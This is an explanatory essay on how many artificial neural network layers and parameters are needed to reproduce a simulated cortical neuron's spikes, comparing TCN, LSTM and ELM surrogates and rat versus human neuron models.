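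For each bin, the surrogate outputs a score for how likely a spike is and an estimate of the voltage at the soma. Training reduces the errors in both.

Ordinary accuracy would be a useless measure of spike prediction here, because a network that never predicted a spike would be right in 99.9% of bins. The team instead used the AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random bin with a spike than to a random bin without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The final AUC was about 0.991. Quanta Magazine describes this as 99% accuracy, but it means that, on average, about nine of the 999 or so empty bins in each second score higher than the bin with the spike. Many of the nine may be near misses, since a prediction one millisecond early counts as an error. The team therefore also measured how closely the predicted spikes clustered in time around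 the real ones.

### A control with a known answer

Before turning to the layer 5 cell, the team tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, the point neuron with a single leaky voltage. It had 80 excitatory synapses that each raised the voltage by 2 millivolts and 20 inhibitory ones that each lowered it by 2 millivolts. The surrogate was as small as possible, with one hidden unit and a window of 80 milliseconds. After training on two hours of simulated activity, the surrogate reached an AUC of 0.9973.

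The network learned positive weights for the excitatory synapses and negative weights for the inhibitory ones, although nobody had labelled the inputs. The weights also shrink exponentially with the time since an input arrived, and the team could recover the neuron's 20-millisecond time constant from that curve. An input loses more than 98% of its effect over four time constants, or 80 milliseconds, so a window of that length leaves out very little.

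The surrogate predicted the voltage less well, explaining 79.8% of its variance, probably because an integrate-and-fire neuron resets after each spike. The surrogate has no record of the neuron's earlier spikes, so it can't discount input that arrived before the last spike.

The control matters because a result like "seven layers" would be little evidence about dendrites if the method always produced a deep network. In the control, training found a tiny network when one existed. It could still miss a small network for a more complicated cell, so any depth it finds is an upper bound on the depth needed.

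### Seven layers for the layer 5 cell

No network that small worked for the layer 5 neuron. Beniaguev, Segev and London tried many fully connected networks, in which only the first layer receives past input and the higher layers combine its results for a single moment, but none fit well. The first network to succeed was a TCN with seven hidden layers, 128 channels per layer and a 153-millisecond window. They report an AUC of 0.9911 on input not used in training. The network's voltage estimates were typically off by 0.71 millivolts and explained 94.6% of the variance.

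The network's seven layers of 128 channels make 896 channels, which is roughly the source of the popular figure of 1,000 artificial neurons per real one. *In the Spotlight*, from the Hebrew University's brain research centre (ELSC), gives a figure of 600 to 900. Both figures count each channel as one unit, but a channel is very large. If the filters in the first layer covered 50 milliseconds, each channel there would have 1,278 × 50 = 63,900 weights, several times the number of synapses on a typical rodent pyramidal neuron. The higher layers also use each channel's output at many different moments, so a network that did not reuse its channels over time would need far more than 896 units. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues put the seven-layer network at around 10 million trainable parameters, and later matched its spike predictions with far fewer.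 London told Quanta Magazine that needing 1,000 artificial neurons does not make a biological one exactly 1,000 times as complex.

The first layer's weights give some idea of how the surrogate works. One channel has large weights for synapses on the basal dendrites and on the side branches of the apical dendrite, and negligible weights for those on the tuft. Another has nearly the opposite pattern, and its output rises when the tuft has received excitation and little inhibition over the previous 40 milliseconds. Filters for the tuft tend to be broader in time than those for synapses near the soma, which suggests that precise timing matters less for input far from the soma, as expected from cable theory.

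### Where "five to eight layers" comes from

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) reported only the seven-layer network when they first posted *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, so it was unclear whether fewer layers would be enough. For the published paper, they trained 137 networks of different depths, widths and window lengths, 75 on the full cell and 62 on a version without NMDA currents. Each network took 2 to 14 days to train. They counted a network as a good approximation if its AUC was above 0.9910. Networks trained on the full cell needed five to eight layers to pass, more than the three or four Beniaguev had expected.

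The table shows the best network the team found at each of five depths. The first two result columns are for random input like that used in training, and the other two are for clustered and synchronous input, which none of the networks had trained on.

| Hidden layers | AUC, random input | Voltage variance explained, random input | AUC, structured input | Voltage variance explained, structured input |
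|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9791 | 91.9% | 0.8786 | 56.7% |
| 2 | 0.9877 | 94.3% | 0.9364 | 75.3% |
| 3 | 0.9893 | 94.4% | 0.9687 | 87.4% |
| 5 | 0.9913 | 95.2% | 0.9651 | 90.1% |
| 7 | 0.9917 | 95.3% | 0.9814 | 94.2% |

On random input, adding layers beyond the second improves accuracy only slightly. The best three-layer network missed the pass mark by 0.0017, which means that about eleven empty bins per second scored higher than the spike, when the pass mark allows nine. The phrase "five to eight layers" therefore suggests a sharper boundary than there is. Beniaguev, Segev and London acknowledge that the exact numbers depend on the pass mark, but say that the contrast between the cells with and without NMDA currents does not.

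### Clustered and synchronous input

The argument that a deep network is needed is stronger for structured input. In training, the input spikes were spread over the whole dendritic tree, so the strong local bursts that set off NMDA spikes would have been uncommon. A surrogate could in principle do well on random input while getting the cell's most distinctive behaviour wrong.

To test this, the team divided the dendrites into 64 clusters of compartments whose voltages tended to move together. In each new simulation they stimulated at most 30% of the clusters. In half of the simulations the input also rose and fell rhythmically, with a period between 15 and 300 milliseconds, and in half there was no inhibition. They simulated about 230 minutes of this activity and did not retrain the networks.

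Every network got worse, but the shallow ones got much worse. The one-layer network ranked a spike below an empty bin in 12% of comparisons and explained little more than half of the voltage variance. The seven-layer network made that error in 2% of comparisons and explained 94% of the variance. The five-layer network was slightly worse at spikes than the three-layer one, but small differences between rows may be luck, because each row shows only the best network at that depth and the team did not repeat the training from different random starting weights. The gap between one layer and seven is probably too large to be luck. It seems that a shallow network can imitate how the cell behaves under one kind of input, while deeper ones come closer to the cell's input-output function.

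They also run much faster than the biophysical model they copy, by about 2,000 times in the team's measurements. That figure is rough, because part of the speed-up comes from running the network on graphics processors and the team made no systematic comparison across hardware. The rest comes from leaving out the biophysical model's calculation of the voltage in every compartment at every step, since much of that detail is unnecessary for predicting what happens at the soma. (A later surrogate, *NOBLE* (2025), runs 4,200 times faster than its numerical solver, but it predicts responses to injected current, not to synaptic input.)

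### Removing the NMDA receptors

The team suspected that NMDA receptors accounted for much of the required depth, because the current through one receptor depends on what the neighbouring synapses are doing. So they removed the NMDA current from every excitatory synapse and left only the AMPA current. This greatly reduced the cell's excitation, so they raised the input rates until it fired about once a second again.

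A network with one hidden layer of 128 units and a 43-millisecond window was now enough. Its AUC was 0.9913, and it explained 95.0% of the voltage variance. The single hidden unit from the control still failed on this cell. A layer 5 neuron without NMDA currents is therefore far easier to copy, but it is not a point neuron.

The removal changed more than one thing, though. The cell needed denser input to keep firing, so the two surrogates were trained on different patterns of activity. Input to the tuft also became nearly useless for predicting the soma's spikes. In the one-layer network, the weights for tuft synapses were close to zero, even though the cell still had its calcium channels and fired an occasional calcium spike. Some of the simplification may have come from the loss of the tuft's influence, and not only from simpler interactions between neighbouring synapses.

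Further simulations support the idea that NMDA receptors and the shape of the tree together make the cell hard to copy. A three-layer network copied the cell more accurately as the team confined the synapses to smaller parts of the tree. NMDA synapses close to the soma were about as easy to copy as AMPA synapses, while those further out on the basal dendrites were harder, probably because the electrical load near the soma makes the magnesium block harder to relieve there. A stronger NMDA current also made the cell harder to copy. In one part of the basal tree, 200 picosiemens per synapse already had a noticeable effect, and further increases added progressively less.

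The study didn't remove the other dendritic currents one at a time, leaving that for future work. In *FCI neuron TCNs* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, 2026), three-layer networks reached AUCs of 0.996 to 0.997 on a version of the same cell with passive dendrites, which hints that those currents matter too. However, that version also had a simpler soma, and the test input was different.

### One branch and four templates

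A network with one hidden layer of four units was enough to reproduce the effect of a single branch on the voltage at the soma. To test this, the team switched to the mouse layer 2/3 neuron model that Branco, Clark and Häusser had used to study the order of inputs. The team placed nine synapses with NMDA receptors along one basal branch and activated them at random.

There are few enough units to examine each one. One adds up very recent input to the part of the branch nearest the soma, and another adds up recent input near the tip. A third responds most when activity sweeps from the tip towards the soma, the direction that produced the larger response in the laboratory. The last combines a long stretch of input near the tip with precisely timed input near the soma. The team describes the branch as matching its input against these four templates in space and time.

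They then activated each synapse exactly once, 5 milliseconds apart, in many different orders. Random training input would almost never contain such a sequence. Branco and colleagues had proposed a directionality index, a single number for how far a sequence runs in one direction along the branch. The index had a correlation of 0.86 with the peak voltage at the soma, and the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.99. The network would be expected to do better because it has many more adjustable numbers than the index, but it had not been fitted to these sequences.

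One hidden layer was enough to copy the branch, even though it contained NMDA receptors, so the depth of the full surrogate can't come from the receptors on one branch alone. It more likely comes from the way many branches combine and the way their combined voltage is converted into precisely timed spikes. The branch experiment doesn't separate these two possibilities, because it tested voltage, not spike timing.

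### What the authors conclude about cortical networks

Beniaguev, Segev and London conclude that cortical networks are deeper than their wiring suggests. If each neuron is equivalent to five to eight layers, a chain of three neurons is equivalent to 15 to 24 layers, rather than the three shown on a wiring diagram. Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind suggested in Quanta Magazine that an image-recognition network with 50 layers might correspond to only ten real neurons. Both estimates assume that layers add up the same way inside a neuron as between neurons, and London warned that the relation between the number of layers and complexity "is not obvious".

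They also argue that a cortical network would learn differently from an ordinary deep network of the same total depth. Training an artificial network adjusts the weights in every layer. In the surrogate, the higher layers represent the cell's shape and ion channels, which learning at synapses does not change. Learning would therefore act mainly on the first layer.

In the formula for that layer, halving the strength of synapse s is roughly the same as halving w_c[s, τ] for every channel c and every delay τ. With 128 channels and 50-millisecond filters, one change at a synapse changes 6,400 weights together, and the cell cannot adjust them separately. The surrogate's 10 million parameters are therefore a poor measure of how much a neuron can learn, because most of them describe fixed properties of the cell. The number of parameters the cell can adjust is closer to its number of synapses.

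There are exceptions. Losonczy and colleagues found in 2008 that potassium channels in a dendritic branch can change after input to that branch coincides with a spike at the soma. Such a change would alter how the whole branch responds. Reproducing it in the surrogate would mean changing weights beyond the first layer.

In the resulting picture of the network, layers that learn alternate with blocks of several layers that mostly don't. The paper also proposes this as an architecture for AI, and Segev has called for replacing each simple unit in a deep network with a small deep network that represents a neuron. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Quanta Magazine that it is an open question whether this would bring any computational advantage.

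## Does the depth belong to the neuron or to the method?

In the summary of their 2021 paper, Beniaguev, Segev and London write that a network of five to eight layers "was required" to copy the neuron. In the discussion, they call that network's size an upper bound, because training can miss a smaller network and they had searched only two kinds, fully connected networks and TCNs. They thought a wider search would probably find a more compact one, and they released their simulated data so that others could try.

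They also argued that the bound might be fairly tight, because the method had produced a one-unit network for the integrate-and-fire neuron. But that neuron is nearly ideal for this method. Between spikes, its voltage is a weighted sum of recent inputs, which is exactly what one unit with a filter over time computes. The control doesn't show whether training would also produce a small network for a cell that is simple in some other way, for instance because it repeats one small step many times.

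### Memory in place of layers

Even in the control, the surrogate has far more parameters than the neuron it copies. The simulated neuron has 100 synaptic weights, a time constant, a threshold and a reset voltage. The surrogate has only one unit, but that unit has 8,000 weights, one for each synapse at each of 80 milliseconds. Most of them only reproduce an exponential decay that the time constant alone determines in the simulated neuron.

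Spieler and colleagues suspected that a mismatch of this kind had inflated the surrogate for the layer 5 cell. Their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron has no window of past input. It carries a short list of numbers from one millisecond to the next and updates them as follows:

s_t = κ_s s_{t−1} + w_s x_t

Δm_t = tanh( MLP( s_t, κ_m m_{t−1} ) )

m_t = κ_m m_{t−1} + λ(1 − κ_m) Δm_t

y_t = w_y m_t

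Here x_t holds the spikes that arrive in the current millisecond, counted as +1 for excitatory synapses and −1 for inhibitory ones. Each synapse has a trace s, which jumps when a spike arrives and then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The traces and the old memory m go into a small network with one hidden layer of 40 units (the MLP), which computes a change Δm to the memory. The function tanh keeps each change between −1 and 1, and λ sets how strongly it affects the memory. The output y, a spike score and a voltage, is a weighted sum of about 20 memory units.

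A memory unit retains a fraction κ = exp(−Δt/τ) of its value after a time step of length Δt. If its time constant τ is 25 milliseconds, it retains 96% after one millisecond. The network can therefore represent a slow decay with one number per memory unit, while a TCN needs a weight for each time step.

Memory carried from one time step to the next can also replace layers. Suppose the task is to tell whether the number of spikes in 64 time bins is odd. A feedforward circuit of two-input XOR gates needs 63 gates in six layers, because each layer halves the number of signals. A device with one bit of memory needs only one XOR gate, which it uses once per bin to combine the new input with the stored bit. The second device has one layer, but its answer depends on 64 operations done in sequence.

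The same is true of the ELM neuron. Its memory of an input from 100 milliseconds ago may have passed through the hidden layer 100 times before affecting the current output. If we drew a separate copy of the layer for each millisecond, the ELM neuron would look far deeper than eight layers. The biophysical model similarly computes each compartment's next voltage from the present ones. So a layer count is only meaningful for a given network design.

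### Passing the same mark with fewer parameters

Spieler and colleagues trained several designs on the data that Beniaguev, Segev and London had released, and used the earlier study's pass mark, an AUC of 0.991. The table gives the approximate number of trainable parameters each design needed to reach it, in total and per input channel (the cell has 1,278). An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard recurrent network whose learned gates control what it stores and deletes.

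| Surrogate | Parameters | Parameters per input channel |
|---|---|---|
| TCN | 10 million | 7,800 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 208 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 41 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,000 | 6 |

An even smaller Branch-ELM, with 5,329 parameters, reached an AUC of 0.9915. Its voltage error was 0.66 millivolts, slightly lower than the original seven-layer network's 0.71. The 2021 bound, measured in parameters, was therefore too high by a factor of more than 1,000.

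Replacing the TCN with an LSTM, a general-purpose design with nothing specific to biological neurons built in, gives the largest single reduction in size, about 38-fold. This suggests that much of the TCN's size was needed to handle time without memory, although the networks also differ in other ways and nobody had tried hard to find the smallest possible TCN.

The last saving comes instead from grouping the inputs. In the ELM neuron, each of the 40 hidden units has a weight for every synaptic trace and every memory unit, which makes 40 × 1,298 = 51,920 weights, nearly the whole total. The Branch-ELM first adds up neighbouring inputs in 45 overlapping groups of 100, so each hidden unit receives only 45 sums and the memory. This works because neighbouring channels in the data usually belong to neighbouring synapses on the dendrite. When Spieler and colleagues ignored that ordering, accuracy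 fell. They also specified in advance which synapses were excitatory, whereas the 2021 networks had to learn this. Some information about the cell is therefore built into the design instead of learned, and the count of 8,000 trained parameters doesn't include it.

Results from both methods show that the cell is not a point neuron, because it combines its inputs nonlinearly and a single voltage doesn't summarise its state. Spieler and colleagues fitted a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 1,280 parameters to the same data, and it scored 0.912. At that score, about 88 empty bins in each second rank above the bin with the spike, compared with nine at the pass mark. The ELM neuron needed between 10 and 20 memory units to predict accurately, and it became much worse without its hidden layer.

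More surprisingly, the Branch-ELM only adds up the inputs within each group. Spieler and colleagues take this as support for nearly linear summation within dendritic branches, which seems to conflict with laboratory evidence that neighbouring inputs strongly boost each other. This may be because all the scores in the table are for random input, in which strong local bursts are uncommon. It is unclear whether a Branch-ELM with 8,000 parameters would stay accurate on clustered and synchronous input, which revealed the weaknesses of the shallow networks of 2021.

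How well a network copies a neuron also depends on how it is trained. The blog post *Modeling A Single Biological Neuron With Recurrent Architectures* describes 216 attempts to fit recurrent networks to the same cell. The best, an LSTM with 1.7 million parameters, reached an AUC of only 0.965. Spieler and colleagues got past 0.991 with an LSTM less than a sixth of that size, but their training setup uses roughly 50 times as much simulated activity, counting repeats. The blog's results alone might have led someone to conclude that LSTMs can't copy this neuron.

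The size of a surrogate also depends on how much error the modeller accepts. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) fitted larger and larger ELM neurons to the simulated voltage of the same cell. The part of the error that extra parameters can remove fell as a power law over two orders of magnitude in size. Under a power law, each halving of that part multiplies the number of parameters by the same factor, so there is no natural size at which a surrogate becomes good enough.

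### The figure of 1,000 artificial neurons

The popular figure of 1,000 artificial neurons comes from counting the 896 channels of the seven-layer network. A five-layer network of the same width has 640 channels, which probably explains the lower end of the range ELSC quotes.

Such counts leave out how often the network reuses each channel over time. Suppose the first layer's filters cover 51 milliseconds and those in the other six layers cover 18 each, which would match the reported 153-millisecond window and about 10 million weights. To make one prediction, the top layer needs outputs from the layer below at 18 moments, the next layer down at 35, and so on to 103 moments in the first layer. That makes 364 moments across the seven layers. With 128 channels at each moment, an ordinary feedforward network would need 46,592 units to do the same calculation.

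The ELM neuron has 40 hidden units and 20 memory units, so by the popular way of counting, one real neuron would equal 60 artificial ones. The count for the same simulated cell can therefore be 60, 900 or 47,000, depending on the surrogate's design and on whether a unit counts again each time the network reuses it.

Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain also depend on which model is used for each neuron. With one update per millisecond, the TCN performs about 10 billion multiplications per neuron for each simulated second, and the Branch-ELM performs about 8 million.

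### What an AUC of 0.991 permits

The pass mark is less strict than it sounds, because the AUC only measures how well a network ranks time bins. Producing spikes also requires a threshold, and every bin that scores above it counts as a spike. Beniaguev, Segev and London set theirs so that 0.2% of bins without a spike would pass. At that threshold, the surrogate produces about two spurious spikes per second, or about two for every real one.

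Some of these errors are small errors in timing. The team found that the best seven-layer network's predictions clustered around the real spikes with a standard deviation of 3.1 milliseconds, compared with 7.7 milliseconds for the best one-layer network. The seven-layer network's timing is good, but coarser than "millisecond precision" might suggest.

The AUC also doesn't determine how many real spikes the surrogate catches. Suppose a network ranks every spike just below the top 0.9% of empty bins. Its AUC is 0.991, but it catches no spikes at a 0.2% false-positive rate. A network that ranks 98.2% of spikes above every empty bin and places the rest at random has the same AUC (0.982 + 0.018 × 0.5 = 0.991), yet it catches more than 98% of spikes at that rate. Both networks are artificial extremes, but they show why Spieler and colleagues also compared their models by the share of spikes caught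 at a low false-positive rate, where differences in quality were easier to see.

Two extra spikes a second may be tolerable in a test on one cell, but in a simulated circuit they would become input to thousands of other copies. We can't tell from a good score on single cells whether the circuit would then behave like the original.

### Hard to copy, or good at computing?

In computer science, "computational complexity" describes how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. The 2021 study didn't measure this, because its simulated cell has a fixed number of inputs. The nearest technical equivalent to what it did measure is circuit complexity, which concerns the smallest circuit that can compute a given function. But a trained network that works gives only an upper limit on that size, and failing to train a smaller one doesn't prove that no smaller one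 would work. Depth can also be traded for width. Quanta Magazine notes that a single layer might be enough if it had exponentially more units, though it would probably need much more data and training time.

A model with fewer parameters can also take longer to run. Besides its equations and the cell's shape, the biophysical model has only 22 fitted parameters, while the seven-layer network has 10 million. The biophysical model still runs far more slowly.

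Neither number measures how much useful computing a neuron does. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, first took the result to mean that people might be underestimating the computing power of animal brains by a factor of up to 1,000. In the discussion of that post, Geoffrey Irving pointed out that the study didn't test how many real neurons it would take to copy an artificial neuron. That number might also be large, because each kind of neuron is badly suited to imitating the other.

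Suppose a neuron can fire at most ten times in a tenth of a second and the receiver only counts the total number of spikes. One neuron can then signal 11 values, from zero to ten. It would take 26 such neurons to transmit the output of an artificial unit with 256 possible levels. It would be odd to conclude that the artificial unit is 26 times as powerful as a neuron.

Irving also objected that the number of units needed per neuron might shrink as the system grows. Copying a million neurons spike for spike might take a million times as many units as copying one. But if the aim is only to reproduce what the million neurons achieve together, many details of each cell may cancel out or not matter, and the number of units per neuron could be much lower. The study tested one cell, so it provides no evidence either way.

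Other commenters compared the neuron to things that are hard to simulate but don't compute much. Predicting exactly where a falling leaf will land takes a lot of calculation, but that doesn't make the leaf a powerful computer. Even a first approximation of a silicon transistor takes three equations and 22 parameters, though in a digital chip the transistor acts as an on-off switch.

The leaf comparison goes too far, because a neuron's response depends on synapses that learning can change, and a leaf has nothing similar. St Jules made roughly this reply, and added that the result is at least weak evidence for extra computing power, since a neuron that one artificial unit could copy would clearly have no extra power. That seems right, but the evidence is very weak for anyone who already expected cells to be hard to simulate. By the end of the exchange, St Jules thought a factor of ten was a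 more reasonable guess than 1,000. ELSC also describes the result as showing "potential" complexity, which leaves open how much of it the brain uses.

### One model copying another

All the surrogates discussed so far copy a simulation. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist then at University College London, made this point to Quanta Magazine and added that real neurons might be more complex than the model. Neurons may, for example, store information through changes in gene expression, as a commenter on St Jules's post mentioned, and the biophysical model leaves these changes out.

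The simulation may, though, make the task harder than it should be. The biophysical model always produces the same spikes from the same input. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) points out that recorded neurons vary from trial to trial, and that modellers have to run a set of deterministic models to approximate this variation. A surrogate that reproduces every spike of a deterministic model to the millisecond may therefore be matching detail that a living neuron doesn't reliably produce.

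The choice of input also limits the result. Each prediction depends on 1,278 channels over 153 milliseconds, which makes 195,534 binary entries and 2 to the power of 195,534 possible inputs. The 200 hours of simulation contain about 720 million windows, all generated by one scheme for random spikes. A surrogate learns the cell's behaviour for that kind of input, and a different kind could make the same cell look simpler or more complicated.

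Comparisons between cells are safer than absolute numbers if the method, the accuracy and the kind of input stay the same. The comparison of the layer 5 cell with and without NMDA currents mostly meets these conditions, although the team had to raise the input rates for the version without them. Later work from the same laboratory, which *FCI neuron TCNs* accompanies, fixes the depth at three layers and compares cells by how much error remains. Even then, a cell could score as more complex partly because a TCN is poorly suited to how the cell handles time, and the difference might be smaller with a recurrent surrogate.

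## Are human neurons harder to copy than rat neurons?

Human pyramidal neurons are much larger than those of rats and mice. The review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives an average total dendritic length of 11.6 millimetres for human cells in layers 2 and 3, and 5.5 for rodent ones. Human dendrites are longer partly because the cortex is thicker, so apical dendrites have to extend further. According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, the cortex is about 1.2 millimetres thick in a mouse and more than 2.5 in a human. The extra length doesn't by itself show that human neurons perform more complicated computations. The Jerusalem laboratory that built the 2021 surrogate has adapted its method to test whether they do.

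### Scoring a cell by the network's errors

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, gave every neuron model the same surrogate, a TCN with three hidden layers of 128 channels, and measured how badly it predicted the spikes. The 2021 study had instead varied the network until one passed a mark. The team posted this preprint in December 2024, and PNAS published the study in July 2026 as *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*. Its score is the Functional Complexity Index, or FCI:

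FCI = log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(100)

The index is log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC)) divided by 2, so an AUC of 0.999 gives 0 and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. One human layer 2/3 cell had an AUC of 0.99277 and an index of 0.43, while a rat cell from the same layers had an AUC of 0.99763 and an index of 0.19. Because the scale is logarithmic, a rise of 0.15 means the surrogate makes twice as many ranking errors.

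The sample was 12 rat and 12 human neurons, with three per species from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. The team turned digital reconstructions of the neurons' shapes into biophysical models, with one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite. They adjusted the random input until each cell fired about once a second, because a difference in firing rate alone might make a cell easier or harder to predict. They then simulated 12,000 ten-second runs per cell, kept 1,000 for testing, and trained the surrogate three times from different starting weights.

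The rat cells averaged 0.22 and the human cells 0.38. The published paper has the same averages, which follow from the individual scores in *FCI neuron TCNs*. The highest rat score (0.25) is below the lowest human score (0.31). At the average rat score, about three empty bins per second rank above the bin with the spike, compared with about six at the average human score.

The individual scores also give an average for each layer:

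| Layer | Rat FCI | Human FCI |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues highlight that layer 5 scores highest in rats and layer 2/3 in humans, where the upper layers have expanded most. The evidence for the rat pattern is weak because it rests on three cells per layer, with a p-value of 0.048 and a gap of about 0.04 between layers 5 and 2/3. One rat layer 5 cell scored 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31 in its three training runs, so chance variation in training can exceed the difference between layers. The paper uses the lowest of the three scores, which reduces this problem. The evidence for the human pattern is somewhat stronger, because all three layer 2/3 cells scored above every other human cell.

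### Separating shape from synapses

The human models differed from the rat models in their shape and their synapses. The rat synapse values came from a large reconstruction of rat cortex. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* supplied the human values, which include large conductances and a magnesium block that depends steeply on voltage.

To isolate the effect of shape, the team put rat synapses on all 24 cells. The human average fell from 0.38 to 0.26, while the rat average stayed at 0.22. The remaining gap was about a quarter of the original but still statistically significant (p = 0.022). The other three quarters appeared only when the human cells also had human synapses.

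Aizenbud and colleagues then measured 58 features of each cell's shape. The best single predictor of the index was the total surface area of the dendrites. A straight-line fit to area accounts for 74% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.74). Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised the R² to 0.81. The number of such branches predicted the index poorly by itself (R² = 0.29).

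The best combination of four features reached 0.88, but some of that improvement is probably chance, because the four were chosen from 58 features using only 24 cells. The team also reports that 23 features explain the scores completely, but this is uninformative because a formula with 23 coefficients and a constant can generally fit any 24 numbers exactly.

The team built two hybrid synapses, one with rat conductances and the steep human voltage dependence, and the other with human conductances and the shallower rat voltage dependence. Each raised the index only slightly above its value with rat synapses, while the full human synapse raised it much more in neurons of both rat and human shape. The team attributes the effect mainly to the stronger nonlinearity of human NMDA receptors, but the hybrid results suggest that a steep voltage dependence has little effect unless the conductances are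 also large.

A test on one side branch of a human cell complicates this account. With human synapses, the response rose steeply once about 35 synapses were active together, whereas with rat synapses it was still linear just below 50. The hybrid synapses with human conductances also produced an NMDA spike when 50 were active, yet cells with them scored little higher than cells with rat synapses. So the ability to produce an NMDA spike is not enough for a high index, possibly because scattered random input seldom activates so many neighbouring synapses at once.

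### How secure are the models?

Physiologists dispute how readily human dendrites produce NMDA spikes, which matters because most of the gap depends on the human synapses. The conductances in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, 0.88 nanosiemens for AMPA and 1.31 for NMDA per contact, are predictions from models of six cells in layers 2 and 3. Aizenbud and colleagues applied these values to human cells in every layer. Testa-Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between human and mouse cells in the balance of NMDA to AMPA responses to weak stimulation. Their result gives no evidence that NMDA receptors contribute an unusually large share of the response in human synapses, though it doesn't establish how strong or how steep human NMDA currents are.

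The p-value for the main comparison, about 10⁻¹¹, reflects how much the scores vary between cells of different shapes, not how uncertain the synaptic values are. Within each species, every cell had the same kind of synapse, so adding more cells would not make those values any more certain.

All 24 models also have passive dendrites. Their voltage-gated sodium and potassium channels are only in the soma and axon, so the dendrites cannot produce the sodium and calcium spikes that physiologists have recorded in real ones. Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that few models of active dendrites have been checked against experiments. Their finding that NMDA receptors drive complexity partly follows from this choice, because those receptors are the main source of nonlinearity left in the dendrites.

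Active channels could change the scores a lot. The layer 5 cell from the 2021 study is one of the 12 rat cells, and it scores 0.23 with passive dendrites. The original version of that cell, which has calcium channels, would score 0.51 based on its best three-layer result, higher than any human cell in the new study. Differences in synapses, input and training may explain part of the gap between the two versions.

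### A worse fit or a greater ability?

A cell can get a high index without being good at computing. A neuron that ignored its synapses and fired at random would have an index of 1.35, far above every cell in the study, because no surrogate could do better than an AUC of 0.5. The biophysical models contain no such randomness, so noise doesn't explain the human scores.

Aizenbud and colleagues state that the values are relative to the network they chose. A network that is too powerful copies every cell well and hides the differences between cells. Dolan (2026) reports in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* that a network that is too shallow also compresses these differences. The team used three layers as a compromise. When they repeated the measurement on some of the cells with two-layer and seven-layer networks, they got nearly the same ranking, which is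 good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the exact depth. But all of these networks were TCNs, so recurrent networks might still rank the cells differently.

The number of inputs also matters. With one synapse of each type per micrometre, a cell with twice the dendritic length has twice as many synapses, so the surrogate has more to learn from the same amount of simulated time. Real human neurons do have more inputs, so this isn't simply an artefact, but some of the correlation with dendritic area may come from how many inputs a cell has rather than how it combines them. The same test on point neurons with different numbers of synapses would help to separate the two.

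Estimates of how many parts of a neuron can act independently come closer to measuring the neuron's ability. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes simulations in which a human layer 2/3 cell could support about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. In a simplified two-layer model of the neuron, the additional compartments and synapses give the human cell roughly ten times the memory capacity of the rat cell. This capacity is a theoretical limit, and it comes from the same group of human models, so the dispute over NMDA spikes affects it too.

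### Recordings from human and rat dendrites

Experiments on living tissue support the idea that human dendrites have more isolated compartments. In *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018) recorded from layer 5 neurons in slices of human and rat cortex, sometimes more than 1.8 millimetres from the soma. A steady signal travelling towards the soma lost half its size over about 455 micrometres in both species. Human dendrites are much longer, so signals from their far ends are weaker than in rats when they reach the soma.

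Dendritic spikes did not make up for the loss. In a rat neuron, injecting current 536 micrometres from the soma triggered wide dendritic spikes and bursts of firing at the soma. At a comparable site in a human neuron, 1,256 micrometres from the soma, the dendritic spikes faded before reaching the soma. Most of the rat cells but few of the human cells fired in bursts when current injected into the soma just reached threshold.

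Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues made rat neurons behave like human ones by electrically separating the soma from the dendrite. When they held the soma's voltage steady to stop it firing, the neuron's dendritic spikes became as narrow as human ones. When they held the dendrite's voltage steady instead, the soma still fired, but no longer in bursts. Stretching the apical dendrite in a model rat neuron, while keeping the total number of channels the same, reproduced the human behaviour. Direct measurements confirmed that one type of channel was sparser in human dendrites.

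This isolation could either raise or lower the FCI. More separate compartments could make the cell's response to its inputs more complicated. But the index only measures activity at the soma, and input that barely reaches the soma can't complicate its spikes. In the 2021 study, the layer 5 cell became much easier to copy when removing NMDA currents made its distant tuft nearly irrelevant. With realistic active dendrites, the gap between human and rat layer 5 cells could therefore shrink or even reverse. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues leave open whether the isolation is a handicap or an advantage, and note that the pattern of inputs in a living brain may compensate for it.

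A 2021 follow-up compared layer 5 neurons from ten mammalian species. In nine of them, the conductance of certain channels changed with cell size according to the same rules. Human neurons had much lower potassium and HCN conductances than expected, according to Medical News Today's *Why are human neurons different from those of other mammals*. HCN channels pass current near the resting voltage and damp the dendrite's responses. MIT News' *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals* suggests that having fewer channels may have let the human brain spend energy on other processes. This is better evidence than the FCI that human neurons are unusual among mammals, although it concerns the number of channels they have rather than the complexity of their computations.

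### The claim about human intelligence

The university's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (Steigman, 2026), made a much broader claim than the data support. It said that human neurons perform significantly more complex computations than those of other mammals, and that this may help explain exceptional human cognition. Nautilus put the idea in its headline, *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* (2026). But the study compared human neurons only with rat neurons, and it did not measure cognition in either species.

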